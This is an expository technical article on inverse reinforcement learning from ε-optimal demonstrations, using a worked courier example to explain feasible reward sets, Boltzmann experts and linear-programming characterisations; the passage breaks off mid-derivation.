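# Inferring rewards from ε-optimal demonstrations, and the consistency test this implies

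## What can an expert's behaviour reveal about the reward it pursues?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from a record of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical reward, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. But for many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which is easier to show than to specify. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, give two reasons for inferring the reward and not just copying the behaviour. The reward helps to explain the expert's decisions, and an engineer can reuse it in a new environment, where copied behaviour may be of little use.

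The question is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost function, and to economists in the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from observations.

### Decisions, rewards and returns

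The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. A simple example is a courier who checks the weather and then picks a route. The state is the weather, which is ordinary with probability 0.99 and a storm with probability 0.01. The actions are route A and route B, and the process ends after one choice.

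A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. This courier's policy is to take A whatever the weather.

The discounted return of a run is the sum r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ gives the normalised return, which is 1 in this example and is on the same scale as single rewards. From here on, a policy's return means its expected normalised return. The courier makes only one decision, which corresponds to γ = 0, so the return is the reward of the trip averaged over the weather.

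Two functions, both defined without the factor 1 − γ, describe how well a policy does from a given point onwards. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. For the courier, V^π(storm) = r(storm, A). The value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards, so Q^π(storm, B) = r(storm, B). The advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is what the agent would gain by that one deviation. If no deviation in any state has a positive advantage, the policy is optimal.

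The occupancy measure d records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For the courier, d is 0.99 on (ordinary, A), 0.01 on (storm, A), and zero on both pairs that involve B. A policy's return is the sum of r(s, a) times d(s, a) over all pairs, so it is linear in the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward.

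### The inverse problem with an optimal expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem in its standard form. The observer is given the expert's optimal behaviour and the whole decision process except the reward, and must find a reward that the behaviour optimises.

When the reward R depends on the state alone, the condition for optimality is short. The agent collects the current reward whatever it does, so the expert's action is optimal exactly when the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and P_a for the matrix under action a. Then the condition is

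(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expert's value function written out. These are linear inequalities in R, which is convenient, but there are too few of them to fix R. As Parr notes, R = 0 satisfies them for any policy at all. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this "degeneracy", the existence of a large set of rewards that fit, as a key issue, and offers heuristics for picking one member of the set.

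Much of the later work kept that plan and changed the rule for picking. In their 2021 paper Metelli and colleagues made the set itself the object of study. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible set is the collection of all such rewards. Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the move as postponing the selection of a reward. In terms of advantages, a feasible reward gives zero advantage to every action the expert plays and zero or negative advantage to every action the expert does not play. The same paper turns this into a recipe. A reward is feasible if and only if, for some function V of the state and some non-negative function ζ,

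r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a) · 1[the expert never plays a in s],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Choose any V, choose any penalties ζ for the unplayed actions, and the result explains the expert perfectly.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives the corresponding definition for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. Both definitions require the expert to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) requires only that the expert's return from the starting distribution equal the best achievable return. This looser definition suits demonstrations better, because they contain no evidence about states the expert never enters.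 For the courier, the strict and loose definitions agree because both kinds of weather occur.

### Why perfect knowledge of the policy leaves many rewards

The feasible set of rewards is large even when the observer knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly. Much of its size comes from three ways of changing a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

A constant reward is the simplest example of a reward that an expert's behaviour cannot rule out. If r(s, a) = c everywhere, every policy has return c, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Behaviour also cannot reveal whether a constant was added to some other reward, because this raises every policy's return by that constant.

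Multiplying a reward r by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so an expert that is optimal under r is also optimal under r/2 or r/100. Exactly optimal behaviour therefore doesn't reveal how strongly the expert cares about the reward.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Let Φ assign a number, a "potential", to each state, with Φ = 0 at any terminal state, and pay the agent for changes in potential as it moves from s to s′:

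r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(A reward that depends on the next state reduces to one of the form r(s, a) by averaging over s′.) Along any run, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted sum, then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). With γ = 0.9 and a run through states of potential 2, 3 and 0, the agent gains 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 on the first move and loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the second, a total of −2. Every policy faces the same distribution of starting states, so shaping shifts every policy's normalised return by the same amount, −(1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)], and does not change their ranking.

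Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to give a learning agent helpful hints without corrupting its goal. The paper also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the decision process, any transformation other than shaping and positive linear transformation may make a suboptimal policy look best. The converse applies to transformations that must preserve optimal policies in every environment. In one fixed environment, as Cao and colleagues point out, more rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour. In the formula for the feasible set, the V terms are a shaping term with Φ = −V. The rest of the formula gives a reward of zero for whatever the expert does and −ζ for everything else, and the additional rewards come from the free choice of ζ's size.

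A less perfect expert can be more informative under one particular model of imperfection. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy (the randomness) of its own choices. Such an expert takes every action sometimes, and takes better ones exponentially more often. If the courier were of this type and took B on one ordinary day in a hundred, the log of the odds would put B's reward on ordinary days about 4.6λ below the other route's. The reward as a whole would still be ambiguous, because with n states and k actions it has nk unknowns and the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. To remove those, the observer needs to see the expert pursue the same reward under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment, and even then recovers the reward only up to a constant. The extra information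 comes from a strong assumption about how the expert errs, and if λ is wrong, the inferred magnitudes are wrong too.

### The courier's reward in two numbers

Let the four rewards in the courier's problem lie between 0 and 1. Define x as the reward of B minus the reward of A on an ordinary day, and y as the same difference in a storm. Each lies between −1 and 1, so the possible pairs (x, y) fill a square.

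Comparing policies requires only these two numbers. Switching to B only on ordinary days would change the courier's return by 0.99x, switching only in storms would change it by 0.01y, and always switching would change it by 0.99x + 0.01y. Always taking A is exactly optimal when none of these changes is positive, which means x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, a region that covers one quarter of the square.

All three ambiguities appear in this picture. A constant reward is at the corner of the quarter, (0, 0). Shrinking the reward moves a pair in a straight line towards that corner. With γ = 0, shaping subtracts Φ(ordinary) from both routes on an ordinary day and Φ(storm) from both in a storm, so the differences stay the same and the pair does not move.

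How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for many kinds of data and use. Someone who only wants to deliver parcels as this courier does can use any pair with x and y both negative. Predicting what the courier will do if the city puts a toll worth 0.1 on route A requires knowing more about x. On ordinary days the courier will switch if x is above −0.1 and stay if it is below, and even years of watching the courier take A before the toll cannot show which is true.

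### When the expert is slightly wrong

So far the feasible set is too large, but it contains the true reward. That guarantee holds only if the expert is exactly optimal.

Suppose the true values are x = −0.5 and y = 0.2, so route A is much better on ordinary days and B is somewhat better in storms. Storms are rare, and the courier never worked out that B is better in them. This mistake lowers the return by only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. But because y is positive, the true reward lies outside the feasible set, which contains only rewards that make A at least as good as B in a storm. A longer log would only make the observer more certain that the courier takes A in storms, and therefore more certain of the false conclusion that A is at least as good in them.

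Occasional slips do even more damage because, as Metelli and colleagues observed in 2023, the feasible set depends on whether the expert plays an action, not on how often. If the courier takes B by accident on one ordinary day in a thousand, exact optimality implies that A and B are equally good on ordinary days (x = 0), and the quarter of the square collapses to a line segment. With x = −0.5, these slips reduce the courier's expected reward by about 0.0005. If an expert occasionally plays every action in every state, the penalty term in the recipe vanishes and only shaped versions of the zero reward remain. All policies are equally good under those rewards, so an excellent expert who is a little careless everywhere would seem to have no preferences.

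Exact optimality is still a common starting assumption. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the expert follows a regularised optimal policy in whatever environment the observer chooses. The assumption is hard to defend for people, who, as Lazzati and colleagues note, have bounded rationality and may be unable to solve the demonstrated task optimally. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* already defines the field by "(nearly) optimal" behaviour. The courier's two mistakes suggest one way to make "nearly" exact, which is to assume that the expert's total loss is at most ε, without specifying where the loss occurs. Both mistakes lose little reward, so this assumption would no longer rule out the true reward.

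## What does it mean for demonstrations to be ε-optimal?

An expert is ε-optimal if its return under the true reward r* is within ε of the best return that any policy could achieve. The suboptimality gap is the size of the shortfall. It has a value for every reward r and every policy's occupancy measure d:

SubOpt(r, d) = max over d′ of Σ r(s, a) d′(s, a) − Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

where d′ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies in the environment. If d_E is the expert's own occupancy measure, the assumption is

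SubOpt(r*, d_E) ≤ ε.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. When ε = 0, it reduces to the looser sense of exact optimality, where only the average over starting states counts.

In the courier's problem, the best policy takes B whenever B is better. Always taking A therefore falls short of the best policy by 0.99 max(x, 0) + 0.01 max(y, 0), where x and y are B's advantage over A in the common and rare cases. With the true values x = −0.5 and y = 0.2, the gap is 0.002, so an observer who assumes ε = 0.01 does not rule out the true reward.

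The size of the gap also distinguishes slightly suboptimal choices from much worse ones. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward values the muffin, cake and soup at 0.99, 1 and 0, and another values them at 0, 1 and 0. Requiring exact optimality rules out both rewards, because both value the cake above the muffin. But the expert's gap is 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so ε = 0.05 rules out only the second.

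### Variants of the assumption

The definition above averages over starting states. A stricter version requires the expert to do nearly as well as possible from every state, including states it seldom or never enters. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use the strict version. They have in mind cases like a racing team with data from professionals, test drivers and young talents. One expert, with policy π₁, is exactly optimal. Every other expert i comes with a known number ξᵢ, and a feasible reward must make π₁ optimal and also satisfy

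|V^π₁(s) − V^πᵢ(s)| ≤ ξᵢ in every state s.

The courier loses nothing on ordinary days and 0.2 in a storm, so the strict version needs a bound of at least 0.2, a hundred times the gap of 0.002 from the start. A bound that holds in every state also holds from the start, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. But a bound from the start may not hold in every state if the expert rarely reaches the states where it does badly. Lazzati et al. describe the setting of Poiani et al. as a special case of their own, but the match is only approximate, because the definition in Lazzati et al. measures the gap from the start and doesn't require an optimal expert.

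The claim in all three papers is about a policy's average return over runs, not about each recorded run. Suppose the courier earns 0.9 on route A and 0.4 on route B on an ordinary day, and 0.1 and 0.3 in a storm. If storms occur on 1% of days, the best policy has an average return of 0.894, and the courier, who always takes route A, averages 0.892. A single trip in a storm earns the courier 0.1, which is 0.794 below the best average. Most of that gap is due to the weather, because even route B would have earned only 0.3. Luck can also make a bad policy look good, as when a gambler has won every bet so far.

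The policy claim does constrain single runs in a deterministic environment with one starting state. No run can beat the optimum there, so every shortfall is zero or more. If the shortfalls average at most ε, then in the long run at most one run in ten can fall short by 10ε or more.

Lazzati and colleagues also allow a lower bound. Their observer knows that the gap lies in a range [L, U], and the ε assumption is the case L = 0 and U = ε. A positive L is a strong assumption, because it means the expert is definitely not optimal. It excludes every reward that the expert maximises exactly, including constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal. It can also exclude the true reward if L is too high. The courier's gap under the true reward is 0.002, so an observer who set L = 0.005 would exclude that reward. A racing team might have grounds for a positive L if a driver is two seconds off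 the lap record, but if the team knows that lap time is all that matters, it has little need to infer the reward.

The papers also differ in their units:

| Paper | Starting point | Bound on the gap | Rewards and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Starting distribution | At most ε, with a separate ε for each demonstrator | Non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs; normalised return |
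| Poiani and colleagues | Every state | At most ξ, plus one exactly optimal expert | Rewards from 0 to 1; discounted sum without the factor 1 − γ |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Starting distribution | Between L and U | Rewards from −1 to 1; plain sum over a fixed number of steps |

The same number can therefore mean different things. With γ = 0.9, a bound of ξ = 0.1 in the units of Poiani and colleagues corresponds to a bound of 0.01 on the normalised gap. Kim and colleagues would first divide the courier's four rewards by their sum, 1.7, which shrinks the gap from 0.002 to about 0.0012. Below, ε bounds the normalised gap from the starting distribution, for rewards between 0 and 1.

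### ε as a budget for errors

A bound on the total loss says nothing directly about single decisions, but there is an exact formula that connects the two. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is what action a costs. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The expert's gap is the average cost of its actions, weighted by how often it takes them:

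SubOpt(r, d_E) = Σ d_E(s, a) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

The proof uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. At step t of a run, and on average over the next state, the cost of the expert's action is

V*(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁).

Multiplying this by γᵗ and summing over the steps cancels every V* term after the first, leaving V*(s₀) minus the discounted sum of the rewards the expert collected. Averaged over runs, this difference is the best achievable value from the start minus the expert's value. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the normalised gap and turns the discounted sum of costs into costs weighted by d_E. Kim and colleagues prove the identity in this form for every occupancy measure.

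So ε limits the expert's total expected loss, and each kind of error adds its frequency times the reward it loses. The courier's mistake in storms adds 0.002, and accidental slips on one ordinary day in a thousand would add about 0.0005 more. The assumption doesn't restrict which errors make up the total. With ε = 0.01, the courier could take the wrong route in every storm, even if each wrong choice lost the maximum of 1. Or the courier could choose perfectly in storms and take the wrong route on one ordinary day in fifty, losing 0.5 each time.

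Since no term in the sum is negative, no single term can exceed ε. For any action that the expert takes,

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε / d_E(s, a).

This determines how tightly the assumption constrains each choice. On ordinary days the courier takes A with frequency 0.99, so with ε = 0.01 this choice is at most 0.0101 worse than the best one. In storms the frequency is 0.01, so the limit is 1, which excludes nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1. States that the expert never enters have zero weight, so its behaviour there could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the gap. The gap does, however, include the loss from an action that avoids a very good state.

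In longer tasks, the timing of an error also matters. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the first step has a weight of 0.1 in the occupancy measure, so the expert can make one mistake there that loses 0.5, or a mistake that loses 0.05 at every step, and still be ε-optimal. An expert who plays perfectly for 29 steps can do anything afterwards, because the remaining steps have a total weight of only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 in the normalised return. A discounted gap is therefore a poor measure for an observer who cares about late behaviour.

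The formula counts each loss only once. If a chess player blunders away a queen and then makes the best of a lost position, only the blunder counts, since V* is already low afterwards. Poiani and colleagues arrive at a similar sum for their stricter assumption. For each starting state, they add up the discounted losses from actions that the optimal expert would never take, and require the total to be at most ξ. Because this limit applies to each state separately, a smaller loss from one state does not allow the expert a larger loss from another.

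### The Boltzmann expert

The main alternative to bounding the expert's errors is to model how they arise. In the Boltzmann model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × value of a in s).

β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more often. According to Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, psychologists, economists and reinforcement-learning researchers widely use the model. Bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones in this model. For example, a Boltzmann courier with β = 10 and the true values x = −0.5 and y = 0.2 would take B by mistake on 0.7% of ordinary days, and A by mistake in 12% of storms.

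In a task with many steps the model also has to say what the value of an action is. One version uses Q*, as if the expert expected to act perfectly from the next step on. The maximum-entropy version uses "soft" values, which take the expert's future randomness into account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)),

with π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). This policy maximises the discounted sum of reward plus 1/β times the entropy of each choice, so it belongs to the expert that Cao and colleagues studied, with λ = 1/β. The name comes from another way of arriving at the same model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. Many policies match the expert's average features, and the maximum-entropy method chooses the most random of them. As Beliaev and Pedarsani recount, this is equivalent to choosing the feature weights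 that make the demonstrations most likely.

A Boltzmann expert is always ε-optimal for a suitable ε. The entropy of a choice among |A| actions lies between 0 and log|A|. Over a whole run, the expert's entropy bonus therefore lies between 0 and

log|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

The expert's policy maximises the total of reward and bonus, so its total is at least the reward of an optimal policy, which maximises reward alone. The expert's reward therefore falls short of the optimal reward by at most the expert's bonus. The unnormalised gap is at most log|A| / (β(1 − γ)), and the normalised gap is at most log|A| / β, whatever the discount factor.

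With 4 actions, β = 10 and γ = 0.9, the unnormalised bound is 1.386 / (10 × 0.1) ≈ 1.39, or 0.139 after normalising. The bound also holds for an expert who uses Q*. In that case, the same argument applied within each state shows that a choice loses at most log|A| / β on average, and the budget formula adds up these losses. The true gap is usually smaller than the bound. For example, if one of four actions is best and the other three are equally bad, the gap with β = 10 is at most about 0.060, which occurs when the bad actions are each 0.16 worse than the best.

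### An expert who always makes the same mistake

An ε-optimal expert, however, need not behave like a Boltzmann expert. The courier's gap is only 0.002, even though it takes A in every storm, where B is better by 0.2. The Boltzmann courier with β = 10 has a larger gap, about 0.0036. But it takes A in a storm with probability 0.12, so the probability that it takes A in a hundred storms in a row is about 10⁻⁹².

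Changing β does not help. If B is better in storms, the model gives A a probability of at most one half there, and it reaches one half only at β = 0, where the courier would also choose at random on ordinary days. An observer who trusts the model and looks for the reward that makes the log most likely will conclude that A is better in storms, the same false conclusion that follows from assuming exact optimality. Kim and colleagues object more generally that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it is good.

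The model treats errors as noise around the right answer, but habits and false beliefs bias choices in the same direction every time. To account for this, Beliaev and Pedarsani let each demonstrator follow a biased reward, which is the true reward plus a personal deviation. (They write the deviation as εᵢ, but it is an error in the reward, not a suboptimality gap.) A courier who underrates B in storms by 0.3 would see it as 0.1 worse than A, and with a high enough β would almost always take A. Allowing for bias adds ambiguity, because the likelihood of one demonstrator's log depends on the true reward and the deviation only through their sum. A single log is therefore not enough to separate the courier's goals from the courier's systematic errors.

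The ε assumption also covers biased experts. Suppose an expert's perceived reward differs from the true one by at most b for every state-action pair, and the expert is exactly optimal under the perceived reward. The error can raise the apparent return of the expert's policy by at most b and lower the apparent return of the truly optimal policy by at most b, so the expert's gap is at most 2b. Adding Boltzmann noise raises the bound to 2b + log|A| / β. The bound can be very loose. For the courier who underrates B in storms by 0.3, the bias alone gives a bound of 0.6, but the actual loss is only 0.002 because storms are rare.

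### Giving up the likelihood

The ε assumption covers any mixture of noise, habits, false beliefs and slips, as long as together they reduce the expert's expected reward by at most ε. Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free for this reason, although the observer still has to supply ε and fix the scale of the rewards. The observer also loses the information in how often the expert errs.

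For the courier who chooses B on one ordinary day in a hundred, the Boltzmann model with β = 10 puts x at about −0.46, while ε-optimality with ε = 0.01 allows any x from −1 to about 0.01. If the choices of B come from indifference between similar routes, the Boltzmann observer learns far more from the same log. But if they come from occasional roadworks that the log does not record, the −0.46 estimate is meaningless, while the wide interval is still correct.

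Someone who believes in the Boltzmann model could convert it into an ε assumption, but would lose information. With two routes and β = 10, the smallest ε that the general bound guarantees is log(2)/10 ≈ 0.069. An ε that large leaves the courier's preference in storms completely open, whereas under the Boltzmann model that preference could be inferred from how often the courier takes each route.

The missing likelihood also matters when the observer wants to know which of the rewards that satisfy the assumption is most plausible. Under the Boltzmann model, each reward assigns a probability to the log, so an observer with a prior over rewards can compute a posterior. The ε assumption only divides rewards into those it allows and those it excludes. An observer with a prior can remove the excluded rewards and rescale the rest, but this doesn't change the relative odds of any two that remain.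 Ranking the remaining rewards by the expert's gap, with smaller gaps counting as more plausible, would always put a constant reward at or tied for the top, because its gap is zero for every expert.

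## Which rewards remain plausible once an error of ε is allowed?

An observer who assumes an ε-optimal expert should keep every reward under which the expert's gap is at most ε. For a given class of rewards, here all those with values between 0 and 1, these rewards form the ε-feasible set:

R_ε = {r in the class : SubOpt(r, d_E) ≤ ε}.

If the assumption is true and the class contains the true reward, then R_ε contains it too. At ε = 0, R_ε is the feasible set in the looser sense, where only the return from the start counts. Increasing ε relaxes the condition, so R_ε can gain rewards but not lose them, and it contains the feasible set for every ε.

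Lazzati and colleagues accept the same set of rewards even when the expert is exactly optimal. They keep every reward whose gap is below a chosen tolerance, because learning the exact feasible set takes too much data when there are many states. A tolerance of 0.01 gives the same set as allowing the expert an error of 0.01.

The set is also convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is a member. Define a policy's lead over the expert as its return minus the expert's, so that the gap is the largest lead of any policy. Returns are linear in the reward, so a policy's lead under a weighted average of two rewards is the same weighted average of its leads under each. If both rewards are in the set, neither lead exceeds ε, so their average doesn't either.

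Convexity depends on having only an upper bound on the gap. Suppose the observer also assumes that the courier's gap is at least 0.002. The pairs (x, y) = (0.01, −1) and (−1, 1) both have gaps of about 0.01, so both would be plausible. But their midpoint, (−0.495, 0), has a gap of zero, so the lower bound excludes it.

### Describing the set with linear inequalities

Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so R_ε could in principle be written as a set of linear inequalities, one for each deterministic policy, requiring that policy's lead to be at most ε. For all but the smallest problems, there are too many inequalities to list. Kim and colleagues test their method on a grid with 400 states and 5 actions, which has more than 10²⁷⁹ deterministic policies.

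Their linear program avoids the list by adding one unknown number v(s) for each state. A reward r belongs to the ε-feasible set if and only if some choice of v satisfies both of these conditions:

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a (the Bellman inequalities),

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − Σ r(s, a) d_E(s, a) ≤ ε (the gap inequality).

If v satisfies the Bellman inequalities, then v(s) is at least V*(s), the best achievable value from s. The inequalities require v(s) to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted v of the next state, whatever the agent does in s. The same holds at every later state, so v(s) is at least the total discounted reward that any policy can earn from s.

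In the gap inequality, (1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] is this upper limit averaged over start states, in normalised units, and the sum is the expert's return. If the limit exceeds the expert's return by at most ε, no policy can beat the expert by more than ε, so r is in the set. Conversely, if r is in the set, v = V* satisfies every condition. V* meets the Bellman inequalities, and it makes the left side of the gap inequality equal to the expert's gap, which is at most ε.

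For the grid, this takes 2,000 Bellman inequalities and one gap inequality in 2,400 unknowns (2,000 rewards and 400 values of v), which standard software can handle. Because r and v are added but never multiplied together, the program can search over rewards and upper limits at the same time.

The courier's best available reward is 0.9 on an ordinary day and 0.3 in a storm, so with γ = 0 the Bellman inequalities require v to be at least 0.9 on ordinary days and at least 0.3 in storms. The lowest possible average of v is therefore 0.894. The courier earns an average of 0.892, so a suitable v exists whenever ε is at least 0.002.

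The program also extends the earlier recipe for building feasible rewards from a function V and penalties ζ. Here v plays the part of V, and ζ(s, a) is the amount by which the Bellman inequality for s and a has room to spare. Substituting the recipe into the gap inequality cancels all the v terms and leaves

Σ d_E(s, a) ζ(s, a) ≤ ε.

If the expert is ε-optimal, the actions it takes can also have penalties, as long as the average penalty, weighted by how often the expert takes each action, is at most ε. When v = V*, these penalties are the losses in the error budget.

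An earlier version of the program, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), starts from the conditions for exact optimality, under which the left side of the gap inequality is zero. It then adds slack by letting the left side be positive, both to include near-optimal experts and to allow for errors in estimates from a finite log. In this section, ε stands only for the expert's error, and the program above assumes that the observer knows d_E and the environment exactly.

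In a continuous environment, such as one where the state is a robot's position, a program of this kind has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, address this for an exactly optimal expert. They build the unknown functions from a finite set of known ones, enforce only a random sample of the inequalities, and bound the resulting error.

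### From a cone to a thicker set

At ε = 0, and ignoring the limits on the size of rewards, the set of feasible rewards is a cone. If it contains r, it also contains 2r and r/100, because every inequality compares a lead with zero. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in the same space. The feasible rewards are the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d_E, and together they form the normal cone at d_E.

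When ε is above 0, each inequality allows an alternative to beat the demonstrated behaviour by up to ε, rather than not at all. This moves each face of the cone outwards. The resulting set is no longer a cone, because doubling a reward also doubles the demonstration's gap from optimal, which may then exceed ε. Shrinking a reward still keeps it in the set.

Some faces of the cone move farther than others. For the courier, the cone is the quarter-plane x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0. The three policies that could beat the courier's give the inequalities 0.99x ≤ ε, 0.01y ≤ ε and 0.99x + 0.01y ≤ ε. The limit on x moves from 0 to about 1.01ε, and the limit on y moves from 0 to 100ε.

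How far beyond the feasible set can R_ε reach? Kim and colleagues answer with an error bound for systems of linear inequalities that Alan Hoffman published in 1952. If a system has solutions, the distance from any point to the nearest solution is at most a constant times the largest amount by which the point violates an inequality. For the inequalities that define the feasible set, the largest violation is the expert's gap. So for every reward r in the class, some feasible reward r′ satisfies

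largest difference between r and r′ at any state-action pair ≤ C × SubOpt(r, d_E).

Every member of R_ε is therefore within Cε of a feasible reward, and R_ε converges to the feasible set as ε goes to zero.

The constant C can be large. If B is better than A by y in storms, the nearest feasible reward lowers B by y/2 and raises A by y/2, so the distance is y/2. The gap is 0.01y, so for the courier C = (y/2)/(0.01y) = 50. With ε = 0.002, every reward in R_ε is within 0.1 of the feasible set. With ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.5, which rules nothing out because every reward in the class is within 0.5 of the feasible set.

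Kim and colleagues describe C as depending only on the environment, which is right for deterministic experts because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. For an expert who randomises, C also depends on how often the expert takes each action. For example, the feasible set for the courier who takes B by accident on one ordinary day in a thousand is the line segment x = 0, y ≤ 0. The pair (−1, 0) is 0.5 away from that segment, but at that pair the slips reduce the expected reward by only 0.99 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.00099, so C is about 505.

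The large constant helps here. With ε = 0.001, the set again includes the whole quarter of the square that exact optimality had reduced to a segment, because the slips cause a loss of at most 0.00099 under every pair in that quarter. This small allowance removes the false conclusion that the courier is indifferent between the routes on ordinary days.

### Rare states with high stakes

For the courier who always takes A, the three inequalities combine into one:

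0.99 · max(0, x) + 0.01 · max(0, y) ≤ ε.

The table gives the largest value of each difference that satisfies it, and the share of the square of possible pairs that remains.

| ε | Largest x | Largest y | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 1 | 55% |

Almost all the growth in the set of plausible rewards up to ε = 0.01 comes from storms. At ε = 0.01, the log gives no information about which route is better in a storm, but it still limits B's advantage on ordinary days to about 0.01. Raising ε to 0.1 adds only another 5 percentage points.

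These shares are areas, and they equal probabilities only for an observer who considers all pairs in the square equally likely beforehand. An observer who instead considered all values of the four rewards equally likely would give extreme differences less weight. For ε = 0.005, that observer would put the probability of the plausible region at about 44% instead of 38%.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Suppose no policy can have a total occupancy above w in some region of states, as with storms, where w = 0.01. Suppose also that the expert is exactly optimal under some reward that is zero throughout the region. Replacing those zeros with any numbers between 0 and 1 cannot lower the expert's return, and it raises any other policy's return by at most w, so the expert's gap is at most w. If w ≤ ε, assuming ε-optimality therefore rules out no pattern of such rewards inside the region.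 A longer log would not help, because this holds even when the expert's occupancy measure is known.

This can be more serious in a class that allows rewards beyond the limit of 1. An expert with ε = 0.01 could then lose 10,000 times the range of ordinary rewards in every one-in-a-million emergency and still be ε-optimal.

The problem remains even if rewards are kept between 0 and 1, because the other rewards are then scaled relative to the emergency. Suppose B prevents a crash in storms, so y = 1, while A saves a minute on ordinary days, so x = −0.001. The courier's gap is 0.01, so this reward is plausible at ε = 0.01. But the best and worst policies under this reward differ by only 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011, and the courier loses about nine-tenths of that by taking A in storms.

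This applies only to states that are rare by chance, not to options that the expert could often take but doesn't. The courier never takes B on ordinary days, so the pair (ordinary, B) has an occupancy of zero, yet the table limits x tightly. A different policy could take B on 99% of days, so even a small advantage for B would make that policy noticeably better than the courier's. The constraint is one-sided, since B could be worse than A by any amount.

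### A poor ranking can always shrink into the set

Shaping a reward leaves all the leads, and therefore the gap, unchanged. In the linear program, adding a shaping term with potential Φ replaces v with v − Φ. However, a shaped reward may fall outside the limits of the class.

Scale is more troublesome. Let c be a constant reward and mix it with a reward r in proportions 1 − θ and θ, where 0 < θ ≤ 1:

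r_θ(s, a) = θ r(s, a) + (1 − θ) c.

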